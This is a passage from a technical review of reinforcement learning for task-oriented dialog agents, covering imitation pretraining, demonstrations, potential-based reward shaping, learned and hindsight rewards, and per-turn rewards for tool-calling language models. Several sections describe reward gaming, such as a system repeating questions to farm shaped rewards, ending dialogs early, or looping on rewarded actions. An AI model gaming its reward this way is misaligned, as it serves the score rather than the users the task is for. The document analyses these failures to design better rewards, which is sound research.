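Dupty and colleagues provide better evidence of the penalty's effect by comparing two models trained identically except for the penalty. After 100 training steps, they tested both on chores in rooms that had not appeared in training. The share of repeated observations was 61.8% without the penalty and 36.6% with it. The model trained with the penalty found the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for the other. During training, its exploration broadened before its success rate rose above the other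 model's, as one would expect if broader exploration caused the improvement.

Even so, the starting model already completed 4.1% of the chores and 5.2% of the purchases, so training had some successes to build on. The closest case to having none was a type of chore involving two objects, on which the untrained model scored 0.0%. The trained model reached 83.9% on these chores, but ordinary PPO without the penalty had reached 47.4% in earlier published tests. Learning from simpler chores probably made the two-object chores possible, and the penalty may have helped further.

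Neither test is a dialog. ALFWorld describes the same situation in the same words every time, so the program can detect a repeat by comparing text. A user may answer "yes" to two different questions, and the second answer can be essential even though it repeats the first. A user who rephrases the same complaint produces new text but no new information. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact words where observations vary in this way. If the system can end the dialog at will, the penalty could also reward ending it early, because a shorter conversation has less room for repetition.

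## How much do a few example dialogs help?

None of the exploration methods that Lipton and colleagues tested produced a first booking unless the buffer already held successful dialogs. Supervised pretraining, in which the system imitates example dialogs before it learns from reward, shows the system a successful sequence and makes it more likely to choose the right action at each turn. The probabilities for each turn multiply, so raising all of them greatly raises the chance that the whole dialog succeeds.

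### The effect on a five-action call

Williams and Zweig measured how quickly their network learned by imitation. They held back one of their 21 example dialogs, trained the network on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 of the others, and checked its choices in the remaining one. They repeated this for all 21. After one example, the network chose the right action at about 70% of turns. After 20 examples, it did so at over 90% of turns and made no mistakes in nearly half of the dialogs. In a separate test with 11 examples, 590 of its 697 choices (85%) were right.

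The table converts these accuracies into the chance of completing a call that needs five right actions in a row.

| Example dialogs | Right choices per turn | Five right choices in a row | Average dialogs until a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 14 equally likely actions | 7% | 0.0002% | 537,824 |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 6 |
| 11 | 85% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 1.7 |

The first example provides nearly all of the improvement and also makes the reward useful. In an untrained system, the average policy-gradient step for a five-action call is about 660,000 times smaller than the imitation step. When each right action has a probability of 0.7, it is only about seven times smaller.

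The calculation assumes that every turn is equally hard and that mistakes at different turns are independent. If some turns are harder than others, the same average accuracy gives a lower chance of success. For example, accuracies of 87% on four actions and 2% on a fifth also average 70%, but the system would get all five right only 1.1% of the time. The calculation also treats accuracy as the probability of taking the right action. During reward learning the system samples its actions, so it sometimes takes a wrong action even when it ranks the right one highest.

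The 697 choices came from 100 test dialogs, or about seven per dialog. (This is more than the three to five actions in the sample calls, perhaps because the network chose an apology and the offer after it separately.) If each choice independently had a 90% chance of being right, all seven would be right in 48% of dialogs, which roughly agrees with the result of nearly half for whole dialogs.

The calculation can greatly underestimate the chance of success when several actions are acceptable at each turn. *Show Us the Way* (Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to imitate people who helped others plan a trip, a task with 300 possible actions. The network's first choice matched the recorded action at only 21.5% of turns. At that rate, five matches in a row would occur about once in 2,200 attempts, yet the network completed 61% of its test dialogs with a simulated user.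 Presumably, many of the choices that didn't match also moved the dialog forward.

Longer dialogs do not necessarily require more examples. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, an imitator's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most the order of

$$R \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of example dialogs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the imitator could choose from. Dialog length does not appear, partly because a longer example also contains more actions to learn from. The result requires that the expert always act the same way in the same state and that the imitator be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. It is of little use for ten phone calls, because for a network with 19,000 weights the logarithm is far larger than ten.

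### The phone experiment with 100 runs

Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) used the phone task again in *Hybrid Code Networks*, with ten times as many runs. They kept the actions, network size and reward from 2016 but cut the network's input from 112 numbers per turn to 45.

As before, the runs started from 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 randomly chosen example dialogs, and the program repeated the imitation training whenever the network no longer reproduced them. Williams and colleagues report the average completion rate over 100 runs for each number of examples.

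The system could learn a good policy from reward alone, but a handful of example dialogs made learning much faster. Williams and colleagues also tried adding ten examples gradually, one before the first practice dialog and another after every 100 dialogs. This also worked, so a developer who notices a mistake during reward learning can write an example of the right behavior and add it without starting again.

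The 2017 result seems more favorable to learning from reward alone than the 2016 result, in which some runs never found certain sequences. The two are compatible because the 2017 paper gives only averages, which can hide weak runs. If 90 runs ended at 95% and ten at 65%, the average would still be 92%. Using more runs makes the average more precise but doesn't make any single run more reliable. With a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, the standard error of the average is 4.4 points for ten runs and 1.4 points for 100. The shorter input may also have made the task easier to learn. The 2017 experiment is good evidence that examples speed up learning, but it can't show how often runs without them fail.

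### Combining examples with reward

The simplest way to combine imitation and reinforcement learning is to start with imitation and then switch to reinforcement learning. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) did this in *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* for a telephone system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. The system first learned to imitate two-thirds of 720 recorded dialogs between paid users and an existing system. Reinforcement learning over 6,000 dialogs with a simulated user then raised its success rate by 1 to 8 percentage points. The gain was generally largest when the system misunderstood the user more often than in the recordings, and under those conditions it learned to double-check what the user wanted.

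Su and colleagues also trained the system on 200 dialogs with real people. The success rate was 94.5% after imitation alone and 98.2% after further learning from rewards. Each figure comes from about 110 test dialogs, so the difference is roughly six failures versus two and could be due to chance. The high success rate after imitation alone is the more useful result, because people would not have tolerated an untrained system.

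*Policy Networks with Two-Stage Training for Dialogue Systems* (2016) measures the time saved more clearly. In another restaurant-search task, a policy-gradient method needed about 6,000 practice dialogs to converge from scratch. Pretraining with reward on 2,118 recorded dialogs reduced this to about 5,000, and imitating the same dialogs reduced it to about 3,000. Developers still use imitation before reinforcement learning when they train language models. For example, *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) first trains a model to imitate 1,580 dialogs that include calls to software tools.

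A network can drift away from its examples once reward learning begins. Repeating the imitation after an update, as in the phone experiments, prevents this. Another option is to include the examples in every update. *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (2017) minimizes

$$-J(\theta) + \lambda_1 L(\theta) + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

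where $J$ is the expected return, $L$ is the imitation error on a random sample of the examples, and the last term discourages large weights. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the second and third terms. The experiments used the same 720 restaurant dialogs. A policy that had only been through pretraining got worse when reward learning began, but surpassed its starting level after about 400 dialogs. Adding examples to the updates sped up learning from scratch, and combining them with pretraining gave the best result.

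Q-learning can use examples through its replay buffer. Lipton and colleagues filled theirs with dialogs from a rule-based program, but their network learned only what those actions were worth. Gordon-Hall and colleagues also trained theirs to prefer the teacher's actions. They never let new experience overwrite the demonstrations, and they added this term to the usual error in the value estimates:

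$$\max_a \left[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\,\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the teacher's action, and $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The term is zero only if the teacher's action has an estimated value at least 0.8 higher than any alternative. A demonstration contains no information about the actions the teacher did not take, so without the extra term, the estimated values of those actions could be too high by accident.

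In the trip-planning task, choosing actions at random would produce a specific sequence of five about once in 2.4 trillion attempts. An ordinary Q-network completed 15% of test dialogs after 2.5 million exchanges with a simulated user, and stayed below 10% for most of its training. With demonstrations from a rule-based program that always succeeded, the network completed 98.3%. In these tests, the system and user exchanged the meaning of each message directly, without using sentences. When both sides had to produce and interpret sentences, the rule-based program succeeded in 50% of dialogs, the network with demonstrations in 53% and the ordinary Q-network in 10%. The demonstrations taught the network to choose actions but could not correct misunderstandings elsewhere in the system.

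### Learning from corrections

Recorded dialogs rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because experts seldom make one. After a small error, a system that copies these dialogs can therefore reach a situation it has never seen and make more errors. *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a movie-booking system, which performed poorly with a simulated user when trained only by imitation.

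Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, addressed the problem by letting the system make its own mistakes and then correcting them. The method has three stages:

1. The system imitates a collection of recorded dialogs. For movie booking, there were 100,000.
2. It holds new dialogs with its own policy. An expert corrects its record of what the user wants at each turn, and the system trains again on the old and corrected dialogs together.
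3. It learns from reward, with 15 points for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of 1 point per turn.

A simulated user took part in the second and third stages of the experiments. The system's record of the user's goal was completely right at 84.6% of turns in recorded dialogs, but at only 50.5% in live dialogs with unfamiliar phrasing. After 500 corrected dialogs, the figure for live dialogs rose to 67.5%. Reward learning then achieved a higher success rate than it did without the corrections, and 1,000 corrected dialogs gave it a better start than 500.

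Without corrections, the system learned to handle easy requests in few turns but failed on harder ones. Its successful dialogs were shorter than those of the other systems, so a designer who compared only their length would have chosen the wrong system. A system that learned from reward alone, with no imitation, still had a very low success rate after 10,000 dialogs. It had to learn to interpret sentences as well as choose actions, so its failure cannot be attributed to long action sequences alone.

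Human judges also preferred the corrected system. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average rating of its turns rose from 3.99 after imitation to 4.38 after 1,000 corrected dialogs, then to 4.60 after reward learning. In the 2017 study, where the imitation-only system also scored 3.99, reward learning without corrections reached 4.39. By this measure, reward learning alone helped about as much as corrections alone, and using both helped more.

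### Branches that the examples leave out

A few examples cannot cover every kind of request. If two of the 21 phone dialogs show what to do when a person lacks the requested type of phone, one randomly chosen example will miss both of them 90% of the time, five will miss them 57% of the time, and ten will miss them 26% of the time. If only one dialog shows the right response, ten examples will miss it 52% of the time. This may be why some of the 2016 runs with few examples failed to discover certain sequences.

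Pretraining can make a branch harder to discover if the examples omit it, just as practice on ordinary calls can. If none of the examples includes an offer of another phone number, imitation may push the probability of that offer far below its initial level, even as the average completion rate rises quickly.

Designers can choose examples for coverage instead of at random. Williams and colleagues tested this in a customer-support system for people who could not access their accounts. They had 56 real dialogs for training and generated 325 more from the existing rule-based system, so that every expected user reply appeared at least once. The generated dialogs greatly improved the imitating network. The gain was smaller for password resets, which had a simpler flow chart and already had 422 real dialogs.

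A developer can also use the network's probabilities to find where it needs another example. In the test with 697 choices, Williams and Zweig found that 16 of the 20 choices with the lowest probabilities were wrong, compared with 15% of choices overall. A developer could correct these first and retrain the network in under a second. But this only helps with situations that occur in the dialogs under review, so the developer still needs to test rare requests deliberately.

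### Learning from a mediocre teacher

Imitation also copies the teacher's weaknesses. Su and colleagues point out that even a human expert may not act optimally, especially when speech recognition is poor. Imitation can also slow later learning. In *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management*, one algorithm performed well immediately after imitation but then learned more slowly than it did from scratch. The paper suggests that the best weights for imitation were far from the best weights for earning reward. Repeating the imitation separately after every update did not help this algorithm.

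A system can still outperform its teacher if it also learns from reward. Gordon-Hall and colleagues trained a Q-network with demonstrations from the imitating network that completed 61% of trip-planning dialogs, and the Q-network completed 85%. The demonstrations included enough successful dialogs for the Q-network to learn which actions led to reward.

In *Learning Dialog Policies from Weak Demonstrations*, Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen (2020) tested how weak a teacher could be and still help. One teacher predicted the exact next action from labeled dialogs. A second predicted only whether the system should ask for information, give it or do something else, and a third predicted whether a sentence was a suitable reply. When a teacher left several actions open, the program picked one at random. Some teachers learned from dialogs about other tasks, such as booking flights.

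Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and Cohen also used reward to improve the teachers. They had each teacher talk to the simulated user, then retrained it on the dialogs that earned more than 70 points. The table gives the learner's success rate in 1,000 test dialogs, averaged over three training runs.

| Source of demonstrations | Original teacher | Teacher retrained on its successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | |
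| Hand-written rules | 98.3% | |
| Exact next action | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Kind of action | 85.0% | 92.9% |
| Suitable reply | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| Kind of action, from other tasks | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Suitable reply, from other tasks | 26.6% | 68.9% |

Even vague guidance was enough for most learners because it reduced the number of actions they had to consider. The weakest teacher was little better than no teacher until it had learned from its own successes. Learning this way requires at least a few successes, so it could not help a teacher that always failed.

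The policy-gradient method PPO reached 63.3% without any demonstrations, so they were not essential in this task. PPO learned quickly at first but then leveled off, apparently because it had learned to end dialogs too early. The ordinary Q-network therefore failed because of the choice of algorithm as well as the difficulty of the task.

An imperfect teacher can also guide exploration without the system being trained to copy it. Cordier and colleagues had a rule-based program supply half of the practice dialogs as demonstrations, and the system learned from their rewards as if it had conducted the dialogs itself. In a search for restaurants in San Francisco, this raised a Q-network's success rate after 1,000 dialogs from 64.5% to 97.2%. Between 6,000 and 10,000 dialogs, however, the network with demonstrations averaged 87.4%, while the one without them averaged 94.2%. A few bad runs could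 account for the decline. In a search for laptops with frequent misunderstandings, the network with demonstrations averaged 84.6% over the same period, compared with 82.2% for the network without them and 76.1% for the rule-based program. The early benefit was much larger than these later differences between the networks, and it appeared for the Q-network in every task tested.

Designers can also give good examples more weight. *Planning Like Human* (2024) uses a language model to score each turn in the recorded dialogs, then uses the scores as rewards in pretraining. If the scores are accurate, the system can learn more from good turns than from poor ones. Filtering is not always necessary, though. In *Policy Networks with Two-Stage Training for Dialogue Systems*, a human expert gave the top rating to 706 of the 2,118 recorded dialogs. Imitating all of them worked about as well as imitating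 the best 706, because many actions in the weaker dialogs were still appropriate.

### When the examples and the reward disagree

The imitation check in the phone experiments gives the examples priority over the reward. Suppose a developer's example takes six actions, one of which is an unnecessary question, and the system finds that five are enough. The shorter call has a return of 0.81 instead of 0.77, so the policy gradient favors dropping the question. But the program then repeats the imitation training until the system asks the question again. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the policy with the highest return may not agree with the examples.

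Williams and Zweig deliberately treated the examples as authoritative and wanted reward learning to improve the system only where the examples gave too little guidance. A developer may have good reasons to include a question that adds nothing to the reward, such as one that confirms a name before placing a call. If an example is inefficient, the developer can edit it.

With a softer constraint, the system can learn to depart from the examples when doing so earns much more reward. In the trip-planning system, the extra term favors the teacher's action by a margin of only 0.8 points, while the rule-based program earned about 77 points per dialog. If another action has a much higher return, the error in the value estimates can outweigh the preference for the teacher's action. The restaurant system's combined objective offers similar control through $\lambda_1$. A designer could start with a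 high value, while the system still needs the examples to succeed at all, and lower it once successes are common.

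## Can rewards along the way supply the missing signal?

Reward shaping adds smaller rewards during the dialog for what the designer regards as progress, such as finding out which film the user wants. Two failed dialogs can then receive different total rewards, so training can favor the one with the higher total. Novelty bonuses also have this effect, but they reward whatever is unfamiliar, whether or not it is progress. A system trained with shaping may learn to collect the extra rewards instead of completing the task.

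### Paying for progress

Suppose the designer of the phone system adds 0.1 points for every question, because questions usually bring a call closer to completion. A four-action call with two questions then has a return of 0.1 + 0.095 + 0.857, or about 1.05. But a system that asks "How can I help you?" 15 times earns about 1.07 without placing a call. If the user stays on the line, the best policy is to keep asking questions forever, for a return that approaches 2 points.

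Rewarding only new details would prevent the repetition, but the system would still gain by asking for details it doesn't need. For each unnecessary question, it would lose about 0.04 points for the delay and gain about 0.09 for the new detail.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which is a function that assigns a number to each state. At every turn, the system receives the discounted change in potential:

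$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For movie booking, $\Phi$ could be the number of details the system has collected, dropping to zero when the dialog ends. The table shows the extra rewards for a booking that needs three details, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Action | Details before | Details after | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the film | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
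| Ask for the theater | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Ask for the time | 2 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.767 |
| Book the tickets | 3 | Dialog over | −3.00 | −2.572 |

The last column adds up to zero. A repeated question no longer pays, because with two details on record it earns 0.95 × 2 − 2, or −0.1. In general, the extra rewards over a dialog of $T$ turns form a telescoping sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

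The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The final potential is zero, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. No action can change this term, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and the best policy remains the same.

The system must lose these extra points again by the end of the dialog. Otherwise, it could collect three details, hang up and keep the points. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, without further knowledge of the task, an extra reward can make an inferior policy optimal if it is not a difference of potentials. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards.

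### Does shaping help before the first success?

Whether rewards along the way help depends on the training algorithm. Potential-based rewards add the same constant to every dialog's return, so they would not change the policy-gradient update that Williams and Zweig used once the baseline had adjusted. Nor would they change GRPO's update when it scores whole attempts at the same task. Counting only the rewards that follow each action doesn't help either, because the extra rewards from turn $t$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, whatever the system does at that turn.

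A designer could drop the repayment so that a failure with four details earns more than a failure with one. The policy gradient could then learn from failures, but the guarantee would no longer hold. For instance, the system might settle for a safe partial result when a full booking is uncertain.

Q-learning can benefit from potential-based rewards because each update uses information from only one step ahead. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. The two also behave identically for many ways of choosing actions. Shaping is therefore related to the optimistic starting values that Jin and colleagues used, except that the designer raises the values where progress seems likely.

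This example uses the five-action task with 14 choices at each turn and assumes that any mistake ends the dialog. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is the number of right actions so far. A greedy system with a learning rate of 1 keeps a table of estimates, each starting at $\Phi(s)$. At the second turn, every action starts with an estimate of 1. A wrong action's estimate drops to 0, so the system tries another. The right action leads to a state with a potential of 2, so its estimate rises to 1.9 and the system repeats it in the next dialog. On average, the system fails 6.5 times at each of the last four turns before finding the right action. It fails 13 times on average at the first turn, where all estimates start at 0 and a failure leaves them unchanged. The first success therefore takes about 40 dialogs on average, compared with 537,824 for random choice.

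This is an ideal case, because the designer already knows the right actions and has built them into $\Phi$. A count of details is a cruder guide. In the call to Frank, who has no cellphone number, the system has a name and a phone type on record after the first request. Replacing "cellphone" with "work" doesn't raise the count, so the potential doesn't reward the step the system most needs to discover. Counting only details that match the directory would work better. In a neural network, a series of failures can also weaken the initial guidance, as it can other optimistic starting values.

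### Learning the reward from human dialogs

Good measures of progress are hard to write by hand. In *Curriculum Learning Based on Reward Sparseness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Saito (2018) argues that detailed rewards for dialog require domain knowledge and human evaluation of many conversations. Another option is to learn the reward from examples of good dialogs.

Peng and colleagues did this for movie booking with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish an expert's actions from those of the new system. The expert was a previously trained system that supplied 50 successful dialogs. The new system received more reward for actions that resembled the expert's, and the discriminator continued to train on the new system's latest dialogs. Training alternated between this learned reward and the ordinary one. Over five runs, the average success rate was 87.5%, compared with 81.2%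 for the ordinary reward alone, and the average dialog was about two turns shorter. However, both systems had first learned from rule-based examples, so neither had to find its first success without help.

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, applied the idea to the multi-task dialogs in MultiWOZ. Their reward estimator gives a score $f$ to each action in its situation. Its training raises the scores of actions in human dialogs and lowers the scores of the system's own actions:

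$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[f\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{system}}\left[f\right]$$

The score has two learned parts:

$$f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ are a potential-based reward, which lets the estimator represent how promising a situation is separately from how good an action is. At each turn, the system receives the reward $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The term $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is larger for less probable actions, which discourages the policy from settling on one action too early.

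The table compares this reward with three alternatives, using a rule-based simulated user.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-written: 80 for success, −40 for failure, −1 per turn | 59.1% |
| Learned score for the whole dialog, from an earlier method | 61.2% |
| Learned score for each turn, paid as a sum at the end | 76.4% |
| Learned score for each turn, paid at that turn | 86.5% |

The third row separates the content of the reward from its timing. Even when the learned reward was given only at the end, the system did 17 points better than with the hand-written reward. Giving the learned reward at each turn added another 10 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from a more informative reward, and a smaller part from receiving it earlier.

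Human judges agreed with the ranking when they compared 100 pairs of dialogs from the systems in the first and last rows. They judged the system trained with the learned reward more successful in 59 pairs and less successful in 10. But its advantage nearly disappeared with a neural simulated user that often gave unreasonable replies, where the success rates were 19.7% with the learned reward and 18.3% with the hand-written one.

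In principle, such a reward could guide a system that has never succeeded, because the estimator needs successful human dialogs but no successes by the system. The experiment did not test this, since all the systems began by imitating human dialogs.

### Why the learned reward needs an opponent

Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, tested what the contest between system and estimator contributes by removing the part of the training that lowers the scores of the system's own actions. The estimator then gave high scores to anything that occurred in human dialogs, and the system increasingly produced loops, in which it repeated the same action in the same state. In their illustration, the system keeps asking whether the user would like to try a restaurant, while the user keeps asking for details about it.

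Each repetition looks reasonable by itself and earns another reward, the same flaw as in the bonus for every question. The contest corrects this because the estimator lowers an action's score once the system repeats it more often than people do, so repeating it stops earning rewards.

Shimoyama and colleagues then achieved the same effect without a contest. They trained an estimator once to distinguish human actions from random ones, kept it fixed, and subtracted 30,000 points whenever the system repeated an action in the same state. Averaged over five runs, this simpler method outperformed the original, whose success rate declined after the tenth round of training. The original system had begun ending too many dialogs by telling the user that nothing matched the request. The decline did not occur when the researchers removed dialogs containing this action from the human examples.

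### Turning failures into smaller successes

A failed dialog often completes part of the task. Hindsight methods store such a dialog as a success at a smaller goal, so the system can learn from what it did right. *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* (Lu, Zhang and Chen, 2018) adapts this idea from robotics to movie booking and presents two versions of it.

The first, trimming, keeps the opening of a failed dialog up to a point where the system had met part of the user's goal. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants to see *Zootopia* in Seattle at 9:10 pm. The system learns the film, the time and the city, but then asks for the film repeatedly until the dialog fails. Trimming stores the useful opening as a successful dialog with a user who had only those three requirements. The reward is 1 point per requirement, minus the usual penalty for each turn. A real booking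 earns 80 points, so the system still has a strong incentive to finish the task.

The second version, stitching, joins the opening of a failed dialog to the ending of a successful one. At the join, both dialogs must have met the same partial goal, and the system must be in nearly the same state. One real success can supply the ending for many failed dialogs, but stitching needs at least one real success to start.

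Lu and colleagues also tested a cold start, removing the usual imitation stage and reducing the replay buffer from 100,000 entries to 1,000. Q-learning completed no tasks, whether it used ordinary replay or drew more often on entries with large prediction errors. Both hindsight methods exceeded a 50% success rate. Stitching did better than trimming, and using both worked best.

Stitching needs a real success, so its runs must have found at least one by chance, which is plausible with only 11 actions. The ordinary learners may have found some too and then lost them, because a buffer of 1,000 entries holds only about 50 dialogs of 20 system turns each. Trimming can start from failures alone, so its result is better evidence that smaller goals can help a run reach its first success. But trimming requires a simulator that can check which parts of the user's goal the system has met, and a real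 user would not normally provide that information.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Dialog Policy Learning with Hindsight and User Modeling*, combined stitching with a learned model of the user, which supplied extra practice. Their system reached a 75% success rate after about 70 dialogs with the main simulator, while none of three earlier methods did comparably well within 150. At first, the combination was slower than hindsight alone because the user model also had to learn. The replay buffer already held 100 dialogs when the test began.

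Designers can also choose the smaller goals in advance. When every simulated user's goal had at least eight details, Saito's Q-learning system had a success rate of zero throughout 1,200 rounds of 100 dialogs, even though its buffer initially held rule-based dialogs. The system did learn to serve such users when training also included easier goals at the start, some with as few as two details, and then removed them in stages.

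### When sensible rewards made a language model worse

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) studies per-turn rewards on the airline tasks in Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. In each task, a language model talks to a user played by another language model, looks up reservations, and makes changes within the airline's rules. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the correct one. Each task also has a list of the correct software calls, so researchers can reward individual turns.

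Their first set of rewards followed common sense. The model earned 1 point for an exact match with a call on the list, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for looking something up, and 0.1 for another call that changed the database. It lost 0.1 for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call. The table shows success rates on 50 separate test tasks with four attempts each.

| Training | 30-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
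|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| GRPO with outcome reward only | 54.0% | Not reported |
| Per-turn normalization, outcome reward only | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| Per-turn normalization, intuitive rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Calibrated per-turn rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

The intuitive rewards left both models worse than before training. Modecrua and colleagues looked for the cause in group normalization, the comparison between attempts that GRPO also uses. For attempt $i$, the weight on the action at turn $k$ was

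$$A_{i,k} = \frac{o_i - \mu_o}{\sigma_o} + \sum_{l \ge k} \frac{r_{i,l} - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $r_{i,l}$ is the reward at turn $l$. Each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is a mean and standard deviation over the group of four attempts. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.)

Suppose all four attempts begin by looking up the customer's reservations, and two of them later fail. Every look-up earns 0.3, the group average, so its normalized reward is zero. The outcome term is −0.87 in the failed attempts. Leaving aside rewards for later turns, training on each failed attempt therefore makes the look-up less likely, although the successful attempts needed it too.

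The successful attempts have the opposite effect on the look-up, so the two effects cancel in this example. They did not cancel in the recorded data, where the average weight on look-ups was +0.05 from the per-turn rewards alone and −0.65 with the outcome included. A reward meant to encourage look-ups was too weak to prevent training from discouraging them.

### Calibrating the rewards

Modecrua and colleagues proposed setting the rewards from evidence instead of intuition:

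1. Collect attempts and classify every turn as an exact match, a partial match, a look-up, an error and so on.
2. For each type, measure the correlation between its presence in an attempt and the attempt's success.
3. Make the reward proportional to this correlation, or set it to zero if the correlation is weak.
4. Normalize the rewards and check that the resulting weights encourage or discourage each type as intended.
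5. If they do not, collect new attempts and repeat. Two or three rounds were enough.

In an analysis of 5,952 attempts, exact matches appeared in 68.4% of successes and 1.3% of failures, so they kept their reward of 1. Look-ups were equally common in both, so their reward fell from 0.3 to zero. Calls that changed the database but were not on the list were more common in failures, so their reward fell from 0.1 to −0.1. The rewards were still partly a matter of judgment, because errors were much more strongly associated with failure than these unlisted changes, yet both ended up at −0.1.

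The researchers also revised the formula, discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn and reducing the separate outcome term to 30% of its original weight. With the intuitive rewards, these changes raised the larger model's success rate only from 54.0% to 56.5%.

Reversed signals explain only a small part of the drop from 68.0% to 54.0%. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the drop to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the outcome-only run. They attribute another 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns, and only 5%, or less than 1 point, to rewards that pushed actions in the wrong direction. A comparison at equal learning rates would better measure the harm that intuitive rewards do.

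The difference between the two outcome-only methods is also hard to interpret. Without per-turn rewards, the formula above weights every turn equally, as GRPO does, so per-turn normalization alone should not produce the gap between 54.0% and 68.0%. Training length may have contributed, because the GRPO run lasted 480 steps and the other lasted 60, and the smaller model's outcome-only run declined after step 70.

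Calibration itself added little for the larger model. The increase from 68.0% to 69.5% is three more successes in 200 attempts, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs. The results support checking per-turn rewards before using them, but they are weak evidence that calibrated rewards beat a plain outcome reward.

Both models completed more than half of the tasks before training, so neither faced an exploration failure. Calibration could not begin in a run without successes, because there would be no correlation with success to measure. A reward for exact matches could help such a run by giving credit for a correct call in a failed attempt. But that credit depends on a list of correct actions, which provides much of the information in an example dialog.

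### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

Per-turn rewards can be useful for finding successes even if they are unreliable as a final goal. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, therefore used them only for exploration. They first trained a language model to predict an attempt's final reward as a sum of contributions from its individual steps. These contributions served as the per-step rewards in a repeating cycle:

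1. Copy the main model and train the copy on per-step rewards for three updates.
2. Let the copy attempt tasks, replace its per-step rewards with the outcome reward, and store the attempts.
3. Train the main model on outcome rewards for three updates. One-eighth of the training data comes from the stored attempts with the highest rewards, and the rest comes from the main model's own attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on household chores in ALFWorld and online purchases in WebShop. The table gives average success rates over three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

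| Algorithm | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, alternating | WebShop, outcome only | WebShop, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |

The gains were mostly smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model already tried enough different approaches on its own.

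The main model received the same number of updates in both conditions, but the copy was trained in addition, which could explain some of the gain. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran a control experiment in WebShop that trained the copy on outcome rewards instead. GRPO then reached 64.1%, about the same as without a copy. The per-step rewards therefore seem to have contributed something that more training did not, although considerable uncertainty remains because there were only three runs, with standard deviations above 4 points. Late in training, the method also produced fewer repeated states than ordinary GRPO (623 compared with 1,167).

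Choosing the best stored attempts for the main model to learn from was critical. When the program drew attempts at random instead, success in WebShop fell to 12.8%, probably because most early attempts were failures. Replacing the per-step rewards with the outcome was also important. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on per-step rewards alone, those rewards kept rising while the success rate first rose and then fell.

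In principle, this method could help a run that has never succeeded, because the copy might complete a task in a way that the main model would never try, and the main model could then learn from that attempt. But the per-step rewards come from a model trained on attempts with known outcomes. If all of those attempts had earned zero, that model would have learned to predict zero everywhere and could not have guided the copy. The experiments probably did not include such a case, since the untrained model of the same size that Dupty and colleagues tested already completed a few of the chores and purchases.

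## Can the search itself be made smaller?

An untrained system completes a task with probability $q^H$, where $q$ is the probability of a right action at each turn and $H$ is the number of right actions needed in a row. A designer can raise $q$ by removing wrong actions, or lower $H$ by splitting the task into parts that the system can learn separately. For a call that needs five actions, cutting the choices at each turn from 14 to 7 makes success 32 times as likely. Keeping the original 14 choices but shortening the call to four actions instead makes success 14 times as likely.

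### Templates and masks

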